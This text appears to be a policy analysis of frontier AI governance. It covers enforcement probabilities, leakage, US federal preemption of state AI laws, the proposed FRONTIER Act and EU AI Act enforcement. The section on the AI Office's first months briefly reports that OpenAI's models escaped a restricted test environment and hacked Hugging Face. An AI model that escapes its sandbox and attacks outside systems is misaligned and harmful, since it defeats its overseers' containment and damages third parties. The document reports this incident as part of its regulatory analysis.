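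The third premise against centralisation, that wide membership weakens the rules, matters less for a narrow institution. A body that dealt only with AI chips could achieve a lot with a few members, because so few countries make the chips and the machines that produce them. Cihon and colleagues allow for such a body and mention computing hardware as one possible subject.

Lancieri and colleagues, writing later, were more doubtful that governments would agree. They considered a harmonised global regime unlikely in the short to medium term because governments connect AI with security and industrial policy. They expected states to insist on independence over compute and training data and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. If they are right, agreement will be hardest in the area where a small central body looks most practical.

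*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) favours a federal and polycentric arrangement, with checks and balances among people, states, companies and the most advanced AI systems, which it treats as centres of power in their own right. The proposal assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers little help where authority is divided between the United States and China.

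### When one authority is enough to permit or to stop

For most individual rules, the general arguments don't settle whether the rule must be uniform. It usually helps to ask more specifically whether harm follows if any one authority permits the act, or whether any one authority can prevent it.

If one country allows a company to publish the parameters of a dangerous model, people everywhere can download them. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because everyone's protection depends on the least protective country. Oates's formulas for pollution do not describe it well, because once one country has given permission, it hardly matters how many others do.

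Suppose ten jurisdictions ban publication, and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing to enforce the ban in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one ban fails that year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. To bring this combined risk down to 5 per cent, each jurisdiction would have to reduce its failure rate to about 0.5 per cent. If only three jurisdictions could host such a developer, the combined risk would be about 14 per cent even with a 5 per cent failure rate each.

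A single authority that enforced the ban everywhere would do better than the ten national agencies as long as it failed less than 40 per cent of the time. But if it only wrote the rule and left the ten agencies to enforce it, there would still be ten chances of failure.

Other acts need the cooperation of several parties, and a government with power over any one of them can stop the act. In the Malaysian example, Malaysia, Singapore and China could each halt the training run. Suppose each government independently detects half of all violations and can act alone. All three would miss 12.5 per cent of violations (0.5^3), so together they would catch 87.5 per cent. Merging them into one agency would be a mistake unless the new agency could catch that many by itself. It helps if the governments use different methods, because one may notice what another overlooks.

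Authorities with overlapping powers also wrongly block more lawful training runs. If each of the three authorities wrongly blocks 10 per cent of lawful runs, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 per cent.

These figures all assume that the authorities succeed or fail independently, which is often unrealistic. Suppose that half of the time a common cause makes them all succeed or fail together, while each one's success rate stays the same. The chance of at least one failure among the ten becomes 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40%, or about 23 per cent. The share of violations caught by the three overseers becomes 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 87.5%, or about 69 per cent.

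| | Independent | Half the time together | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten bans fails (5% each) | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| At least one of three overseers catches a violation (50% each) | 87.5% | 69% | 50% |

Correlation lowers the first figure because failures bunch together, leaving more years with no failure at all. But in a bad year, all ten bans may fail at once. For the published model, this is hardly worse than one failure, since a single leak is enough. For harms that stay inside each country, it could be a disaster, because no neighbour would be in a position to help.

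Having three overseers loses most of its benefit if they tend to make the same mistakes, which can easily happen. If all three agencies rely on the developer's own figure for its training compute, a false figure misleads all of them. They would be more independent if one read the electricity meter, another examined the operator's billing records and the third interviewed staff.

The rates in these examples are invented, but the comparison still helps in choosing a kind of rule. When any one authority can let the harm happen, the authorities need a common minimum. This can be a floor, which allows stricter local rules. A ceiling, which forbids them, would add no protection and would leave fewer authorities able to stop an act. The main argument for a ceiling is that it saves companies the cost of complying with many different rules. The American dispute over preemption, where federal law displaces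 state law, is partly about this choice.

### Measuring leakage

A rule that applies in only some places can push an activity elsewhere. Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that moves to a place where the rule does not apply:

L = M / B

Here B is the amount the rule blocks, and M is the amount that moves elsewhere because of the rule. The net reduction is B − M, or B × (1 − L). If a state blocks 1,000 megawatts of data centres and developers build 700 of them in other states, leakage is 70 per cent and the net reduction is 300 megawatts.

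M is hard to measure because some of the 700 megawatts might have been built in the other states anyway. If 200 of them would have been, the rule moved only 500, so leakage is 50 per cent and the net effect is 500 megawatts. Simply counting new buildings in neighbouring states therefore tends to overstate leakage.

Even if the block reduces total megawatts, it may not reduce harm. Total harm rises if each relocated megawatt does more than 1.43 times as much harm as it would have done at home (1,000 divided by 700). This could happen if the new site runs on coal, or if its government never inspects what the chips are doing.

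Leakage matters only if the rule's goal extends beyond the local area. A town that wants to protect its water supply gets the full benefit of blocking the 1,000 megawatts, even if they are built elsewhere. A government that wants to slow the growth of the world's compute benefits only from the 300 that are not. People who disagree about whether a local ban "works" may have different goals in mind.

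### Applying the test to the two sample rules

Under the reporting rule, a missing report harms nobody directly, but it could keep every government from learning of a large training run in time to act. Several governments may be able to find out, including those of the developer, the operator and the host territory, and overlap is useful because any one of them can warn the others. Governments can also differ over penalties, deadlines and what else a report must contain.

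Countries do need to count computation in the same way. Suppose a developer splits a run of 10^26 operations equally among four countries, and each country counts only the computation on its own territory. Each counts 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so a reporting threshold of 10^26 produces no reports. If every country counts the whole run, the developer has to file four reports, one in each country.

Thresholds can differ more safely than counting methods. A government with a lower threshold receives more reports and can share them with one with a higher threshold. A country with no reporting rule poses a greater risk, because a developer could move its entire run there. The developer's home government can limit this risk by also requiring reports on runs abroad.

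The identity rule is closer to the weakest-link case, because one service that skips the check can supply users in many other countries. Governments therefore need a common list of dangerous capabilities and an agreement that some check is required. The method can vary, since one country may have a reliable national identity card while another has to use bank records or passports. Oates's argument about local information applies to this part of the rule, because local officials will usually know which documents are harder to forge.

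A dangerous model can also move from one category to the other when its developer publishes the parameters. While the developer keeps them on its own machines, any government with real power over the company can stop the service. After publication, no government can undo the release alone, so it is best for several governments to have overlapping powers before then.

### Where the older examples stop being a guide

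Fisheries, policing and water management all allow people to learn from mistakes, because the damage usually appears gradually and is seen mostly by the people who can change the rule. If a fishing community sets its quota too high, its catches shrink, and it can cut the quota while there are still fish. Recovery is still not certain. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 and did not lift the moratorium on commercial fishing until 2024.

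Policing is a useful comparison only where the effects stay local. Ostrom and colleagues limited their case for competition between governments to such services. A city that dislikes the patrols it buys can hire another provider with little effect on neighboring cities. But the researchers warned that police work is difficult to measure and that arrest counts mean little without knowledge of local conditions. The number of reports filed under an AI rule would be just as hard to interpret, since a low number could mean that few companies train large models or that few obey the rule.

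Cities in California's water disputes could negotiate knowing that, if they failed to agree, a state court would make a decision binding everyone involved. Rival countries have no court that could do this for AI training.

The comparison is weakest for irreversible harms, such as the publication of a dangerous model or the release of an engineered pathogen. Suppose again that ten jurisdictions each have a 5 per cent chance of failure every year. Over five years, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent. For an ordinary policy this would be tolerable, and even useful, because nine jurisdictions could learn from one's mistake, but if the harm is irreversible, they suffer the consequences before they can apply the lesson.

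Oates answered the charge that local governments neglect the future by pointing to house prices. If residents let their environment decay, their houses lose value today because buyers expect the damage, so current owners have a reason to care about later residents. This incentive works only if people can foresee the harm and the harm falls on the place that causes it. A town whose data centre trains a dangerous model may see its property values rise, since most of the expected damage would occur elsewhere.

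However, irreversibility does not automatically favour a central authority, which can also make a permanent mistake. If its rule is a ceiling, other governments may be unable to stop an act it permits. For publishing a dangerous model, a common floor with several governments able to object is safer.

This arrangement would delay some harmless models. A developer can usually publish a harmless model later, but it cannot withdraw a dangerous one once others have copied it. Delay can still do lasting damage if the model would have helped defenders fix a security flaw before attackers found it. Governments therefore have reason to reserve overlapping vetoes for a short list of acts. The reporting rule does not need them, because a legislature can repeal a bad reporting form the following year.

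## Federal and state rules in the United States

A developer in San Francisco that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must make safety disclosures to California and, from 1 January 2027, to New York. It has no equivalent duty to report to the federal government, which dropped its own threshold in January 2025. Since then, the White House and its allies in Congress have tried to remove state duties on AI companies through legislation, a condition on broadband funding, lawsuits and an agency statement. At first, they proposed little to replace those duties. By early December 2026, none of these efforts had overturned a state law on frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

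### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Preemption follows from this, and American courts recognise three forms of it.

In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces, so disputes are mostly about the wording. Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026) describes a draft food bill that would displace any state requirement "not identical to" the federal one. A state that had banned a chemical in food packaging would lose its ban if federal regulators allowed the chemical. The bill would make the federal rule a ceiling, whereas the federal minimum wage is a floor, so California can require employers to pay more.

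Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for state rules, even ones that agree with federal law. Nuclear safety is a standard example. But in 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste, because the state gave an economic reason rather than a safety one. Congress has passed nothing on AI extensive enough to occupy a field, so developers have little basis for using this argument against California's SB 53.

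Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Courts apply the impossibility test strictly. In 1963, the Supreme Court upheld a California oil-content test that rejected some avocados federal rules counted as mature, because Florida growers could satisfy both by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. Similarly, a developer that must report an incident to one government within 15 days and to another within 72 hours can obey both by reporting to both within 72 hours.

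The obstruction test is looser. In 2000 the Court blocked a lawsuit claiming that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. If Congress deliberately let developers choose how to test their models, a state law requiring a particular test might be blocked for the same reason.

Congress can preempt state law, and so can a federal agency using powers Congress has given it. A president's order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute.

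### What Congress cannot order a state to do

Although Congress can displace a state's law, the Supreme Court has held in three main cases that Congress cannot "commandeer" state governments by giving them orders.

In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that each state arrange for the disposal of its own low-level radioactive waste or take ownership of it. The Court upheld financial incentives that served the same purpose. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress could not make local police chiefs run background checks on people buying handguns, even as a temporary measure. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) concerned a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting. The Court held that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature from passing a law, just as it cannot order it to pass one.

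So Congress could adopt both the identity rule and the reporting rule, and the reporting rule could bind every developer in the country. But Congress could not order California's Office of Emergency Services to collect the reports or state police to investigate false accounts.

*Murphy* also requires a preemption clause to regulate private parties, either by imposing duties on them or by giving them a right to be free of state rules. Courts look more at the clause's effect than at its wording. The Court accepted the airline deregulation law of 1978, though it is worded as a command to the states, because in effect it gives airlines a right to set their own fares. A clause that frees AI developers from certain state duties would probably meet the requirement for the same reason.

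### Cannabis: a federal ban without enough police

State cannabis laws show how much the rule against commandeering can matter. Congress banned the drug in 1970. California allowed medical use in 1996, voters in Colorado and Washington legalised sales to adults in 2012, and 24 states had legalised recreational use by 2025. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress had the authority to ban even plants grown at home for medical use in a state that allowed it.

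But state and local police had been making about 99% of cannabis arrests. Once a state repealed its own ban, federal officials could not order its police to enforce the federal ban, and federal agents would have had to make about a hundred times as many arrests to maintain the old level. Instead of attempting this, the Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2013 to concentrate on priorities such as sales to children and trafficking into other states. It withdrew that guidance in 2018, but the state markets stayed open.

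The federal ban still had some effect on cannabis companies. For years many banks refused them as customers for fear of federal charges, and federal tax law denied the companies most ordinary deductions.

The identity rule would also be hard for a federal agency to enforce alone, because it covers many deployers and millions of users. If Congress adopted it and the states declined to help, federal officials would probably have to work through a few large companies, as they did through the banks. The reporting rule is easier for a federal agency to enforce alone because it covers few developers.

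The AI dispute also differs from the cannabis one because states impose duties that the White House wants to remove, whereas federal cannabis law forbids what states permit. Removing duties takes hardly any staff. If California sued a developer under a law that Congress had preempted, the developer would raise preemption as a defence and the judge would dismiss the case. Federal officials would need inspectors only to enforce whatever duties replaced California's.

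### The Senate vote and the executive order

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Alan Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), the moratorium would have taken funding from states that enforced such laws. Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that has opposed each federal attempt since then to block state AI laws.

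President Trump then acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), objects to a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make states with those laws ineligible for some broadband money. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants, including requiring a state to promise not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

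The order also called for draft legislation to preempt state laws, with exceptions for child safety, states' own use of AI, and most rules on compute and data centres. These exceptions apply only to the draft legislation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

### Conditions on broadband money

Congress can offer states money to do things it cannot order them to do. In 1987 the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 per cent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Such conditions must be clear in advance, relate to the purpose of the money and leave the state a real choice. In 2012 the Court found that states had no real choice when Congress threatened to withhold all their funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which made up more than 10 per cent of an average state's budget. The power to set conditions belongs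 to Congress, so a president can add one only if a statute allows it.

Trump's condition applies to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion. Keith reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) that about $21 billion was left after the states had planned their networks. The order targets "non-deployment" money, which pays for things other than building networks, such as job training and remote medical care. That money has little connection to a state's AI law. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) also argued that Congress had already decided what states could spend it on.

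So far the condition has led to delay but has not been tested in court. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the programme, postponed the guidance it had promised for 11 March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September the agency decided to pay for another round of construction first. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) cites an outside estimate that this could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, leaving $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion for everything else. The construction round began in November and should take nine months, according to Neenan's *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (2026). The states may therefore not learn until the summer of 2027 whether an AI law will cost them any funding.

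Condition 50 of the same programme goes further, limiting states' enforcement of certain laws on broadband prices and net neutrality against companies that receive the grants. Consumer groups urged California to turn down $1.42 billion because of it (Keith, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*, 2026). California took the money in November but wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026).

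The complaint about vagueness has legal merit, because courts do not enforce conditions that a state could not have understood when it accepted them. The sum is only about 0.4 per cent of California's budget of roughly $320 billion, so a court would be unlikely to call it coercive, and it gives California little reason to give up a law it cares about. A poorer state with fewer AI companies might decide differently.

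### Lawsuits and the Colorado law

One ground the order suggests for suing a state is that its law interferes with commerce between states. Courts sometimes strike down such laws even when Congress has passed nothing on the subject. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all of the farms it affected were in other states. A developer who complained that SB 53 reaches training runs outside California would have to explain why that ruling doesn't apply.

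The most prominent lawsuit used another argument. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The Justice Department brought a claim under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, arguing in essence that a duty to avoid unequal results pushes companies to treat people differently by race or sex.

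This argument rests on the Constitution alone, so it does not depend on a federal AI law. If it had succeeded, Congress could not have imposed the same duty either. The ruling would have had little effect on SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks and contains no such duty.

The two sides agreed to pause enforcement. No court ruled on the merits, and the agreement binds no other state. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC complained that the new law dropped important testing requirements.

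The federal government got much of what it wanted without a court judgment, though the lawsuits may not be the only reason. Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

The White House sometimes stopped a state bill with only a letter. Utah's HB 286 would have required developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a house committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

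On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. Under the theory in Trump's order, a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers is preempted because it forces the developer to break the federal law against deceiving consumers. EPIC replied to the FTC's proposal that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

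The FTC's position looks weak. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but does not change the law. In 2009 the Supreme Court declined to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim that its approval of a drug's label barred state lawsuits. The FTC's theory would not help much against the reporting rule either, since filing a report does not alter a model's answers.

### The FRONTIER Act's turn from ceiling to floor

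On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a statute preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would have kept their general laws and their authority over child protection, zoning and their own use of AI. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), the White House also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. The statute would therefore have replaced most of developers' state duties with only a few federal ones.

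Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a different bargain in June. Their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as Hendrix reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). States could still have regulated deployment and use. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. These federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

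The draft would have left a state's identity rule in place and suspended its reporting rule. Some laws are harder to classify. A duty to test a model before release, for instance, concerns both how the developer builds the model and how the developer deploys it. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would exploit the clause in court.

The sponsors then split up the package and introduced its safety rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell a new official in the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish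 a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The very largest developers would need a licensed outside body to continuously assess whether their precautions were adequate.

State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and to sue for penalties. Because their participation would be voluntary, the bill would not compel state officers to enforce federal law, which *Printz* forbids. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. A developer that hid a run for 90 days could owe $90 million, or about 11 per cent of the $800 million that Rahman's 32,000 chips would cost.

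The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last 45 days after a preliminary finding, or for renewable periods of 90 days after a full finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. LawAI, a legal research institute, had supported legislation partly because the powers federal officials might otherwise use give the developer no due process.

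Section 9 of the July version barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It preserved general laws, rules for deployers and users, and laws protecting children. Trahan and Obernolte had argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks cross state lines. That is a good reason for a national minimum, but not for preventing a state such as California from requiring more.

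In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan's office published a new summary with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her office had not released the full text by the end of the month.

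### Which state duties would survive

According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft could have preempted California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which apply to developers of frontier models. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* lists transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as common features, and Illinois's requirement for outside audits as its main difference from the others. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, while New York gives them 72 hours.

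| State duty | States | Under the July ceiling | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | All three | Falls | Survives if it asks more than federal law or covers more companies |
| Report serious incidents | All three | Falls | Survives if the deadline is shorter or more incidents count |
| Pay for outside audits | Illinois | Falls | Survives if stricter than the federal audit |
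| Protect whistleblowers | All three | Probably survives | Survives |
| Obey general consumer, privacy and civil-rights law | All three | Survives | Survives |

The ceiling probably leaves state whistleblower protections in place because they are not among the three areas in Section 9. Those protections could matter a good deal, since ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the federal bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

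The ceiling column depends on what "new" means. If it refers to laws passed after the federal act, the three existing laws would stay in force and only later ones, such as a revived Utah bill, would be preempted. If it refers to any duty beyond the federal ones, all three laws would lose their main provisions. The summary from Trahan's office names the three laws as the targets, which supports the broader reading, but judges would start from the text of the bill.

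The company's size matters as well as the duty. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model above 10^26 operations. Alder has annual revenue of $600 million and has spent $800 million on AI development in three years, while Birch has revenue of $100 million and has spent $2 billion. Renting 32,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour costs about $140 million, which Alder's budget easily covers.

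California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million, which include Alder but not Birch. The federal bill's $1 billion spending test covers Birch but not Alder. If the bill set a ceiling on state rules, Alder would no longer have to publish a safety framework, although it would still have to report incidents to the federal government. If it set a floor, Alder would keep its state duty and Birch would gain a federal one.

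### Who decides whether a state law is "more protective"

If the federal statute doesn't specify who determines whether a state law is weaker than the federal one, judges decide. A developer could ask a federal court to block the state law, or wait for the state to sue and then argue that the law is weaker. Courts in different parts of the country could disagree for years before the Supreme Court settled the question.

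Congress could let a federal agency decide which state rules stand, as it did for trucks. Under a 1984 law, the transport secretary reviews state rules on truck safety and can block a stricter one that brings no safety benefit or puts an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. California's meal and rest break rules for drivers were stricter than the federal rules in both 2008 and 2018. The agency responsible refused to review them in 2008, reasoning that they were not safety rules, but reversed its position in 2018 and blocked them. An appeals court upheld the 2018 decision in 2021.

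The Commerce Department is the obvious agency for AI, and the FRONTIER Act would place its new official there. Trump ordered the same department to list onerous state laws. If the department controlled federal minimum standards, then after an election it could make them the strictest rules states may impose.

Congress could also define the term, as federal rules on medical privacy do. Those rules let "more stringent" state laws stand and define them mainly as laws that give patients more privacy or better access to their own records. Courts apply that test to one provision at a time. Under the same approach, if a federal AI law required incident reports within 72 hours and an annual audit, while a state required reports within 24 hours and no audit, the 24-hour deadline would survive and the federal audit would still apply. A judge who compared the two laws as wholes would have to decide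 whether faster reports are worth more than audits.

For some duties, it is unclear which of two provisions is more protective, even when they are compared individually. A state might require developers to publish the full results of tests for dangerous capabilities. This would inform the public, but it could also help attackers find a model suited to their purpose. A definition of "protective" would have to specify whether it means more disclosure or less risk.

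### The cost of different state rules

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that supports preempting state AI laws, estimated in November 2025 that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

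About 94 per cent of the figure depends on how much state laws slow the adoption of AI. If that effect were half as large, the saving would fall to about $320 billion. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law, and most of these had nothing to do with frontier developers. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what Congress would gain by displacing three laws that apply to a few very large companies.

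CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a more specific case at a debate in Washington on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said that some online-safety laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. He also argued that small businesses bear the heaviest costs and may withdraw from difficult states. Both points apply more to the identity rule than to the reporting rule, because small businesses do not train models above 10^26 operations.

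Butler wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing state laws. At the debate, he suggested that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption. That would resolve clashes between state and federal law, but a company facing conflicting laws in two states would still have to run its service differently in each or persuade Congress to choose between them.

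Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, wanted the states to keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he objected to suspending state laws for three years, because AI changes too quickly. His division resembles the FRONTIER Act's, though he plans to bring back his own frontier bill in the coming session.

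Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler did not expect one either. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes the timing as uncertain under divided government. From January the Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance. They will have at least 259 seats in the House, where overriding a veto takes 290 votes if every member votes. A federal floor would therefore need Republican support, and a federal ceiling would need Democratic votes in both houses.

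## Central rules carried out by others: the European Union and China

The US Congress may not order state officials to enforce a federal law, but the European Union does roughly that with its members. Its laws can bind companies directly, and the 27 member states must appoint and pay many of the officials who apply them. China's central government also leaves much of the enforcement to provinces and cities, though it can remove their leaders if they disobey. Both systems allow the centre to regulate far more than its own staff could handle, but the results depend on how hard each member state, province or city works at enforcement.

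### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act treats models separately from the systems that companies build on them. Marcelin (2026) calls the result a hybrid in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has exclusive power over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and exercises it through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their name and methods come from product safety law, under which officials check toys and machinery already on sale.

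Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", though that threshold is under review. Developers must notify the Commission when they are developing such a model, according to its *General FAQ*. The EU's reporting rule starts at a tenth of the computation that triggers California's.

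In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved more supervision to the EU level. The AI Office alone now supervises a system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. RGPD's *Article 75* lists exceptions, including systems provided by police and border authorities and AI in regulated products. The office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. In both cases it supervises the system's provider, while national authorities still supervise companies that only use the system.

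The AI Office supervises both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT. If a German company builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises the model and a German authority supervises the tool. If German officials suspect that a fault in the tool comes from the model, they can ask the Commission to act under Article 88 of the Act, but they cannot enforce the model rules themselves. Enforcement of an EU identity rule would probably be divided in the same way, with the AI Office responsible for developers that serve their own models and national authorities responsible for most companies that serve someone else's.

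### Powers in force and duties postponed

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce a risk, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

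The percentage is the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million, far more than the penalty for a single violation of California's SB 53. For practices that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring, the maximum is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

National authorities can monitor systems remotely, order corrections, impose penalties, and obtain documents, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. For now, they have fewer rules to enforce than legislators first planned, because the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Most of these systems, including those used in hiring and education, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. High-risk AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

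The transparency rules and prohibitions already apply. Chatbots must tell users that they are not human, and companies must label deepfakes. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that new bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on sexual content made without the subject's consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

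In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many recent safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Act may not fully cover that incident, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that called this a murky area for enforcement.

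The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the *New York Times* put its AI safety unit at about 40 in September. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a European think tank, for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, but the office still needs staff to run investigations.

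In an open letter in November, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including the ones about compute. Forty people can read the replies of 30 companies but could hardly test them all.

Four months is too short to judge the AI Office, and it makes sense to ask questions before ordering anything. But powers that an authority never uses are a common sign of weak enforcement, so a better test will be whether the office evaluates a model after getting an unsatisfactory answer, and how long it takes to do so.

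### Sixteen governments behind schedule

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. A month later, only seven of the 27 were on the Commission's list, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). By April 2026 the Commission listed eight, and three of those still awaited final national approval.

The Greek newspaper *Oikonomikos Tachydromos* (2026) reported on 9 November, 15 months after the deadline, that 16 governments had still not made a final choice of authority, and that the Commission had confirmed the figures. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named no authority, and ten others had made only a provisional choice. The remaining 11 governments had made their final choice.

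The picture looks fuller in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), whose database lists 72 bodies in 30 European countries, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. The database includes bodies that were not yet on the Commission's lists. For example, it names regulators for Austria and Belgium, although the Commission counted neither country as having designated one. A government can announce a regulator long before the regulator has the legal power to impose fines.

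About two-thirds of these countries divide the work among existing regulators, such as those for banking, telecoms and data protection. These regulators know their industries, but a company may have to deal with several of them in one country.

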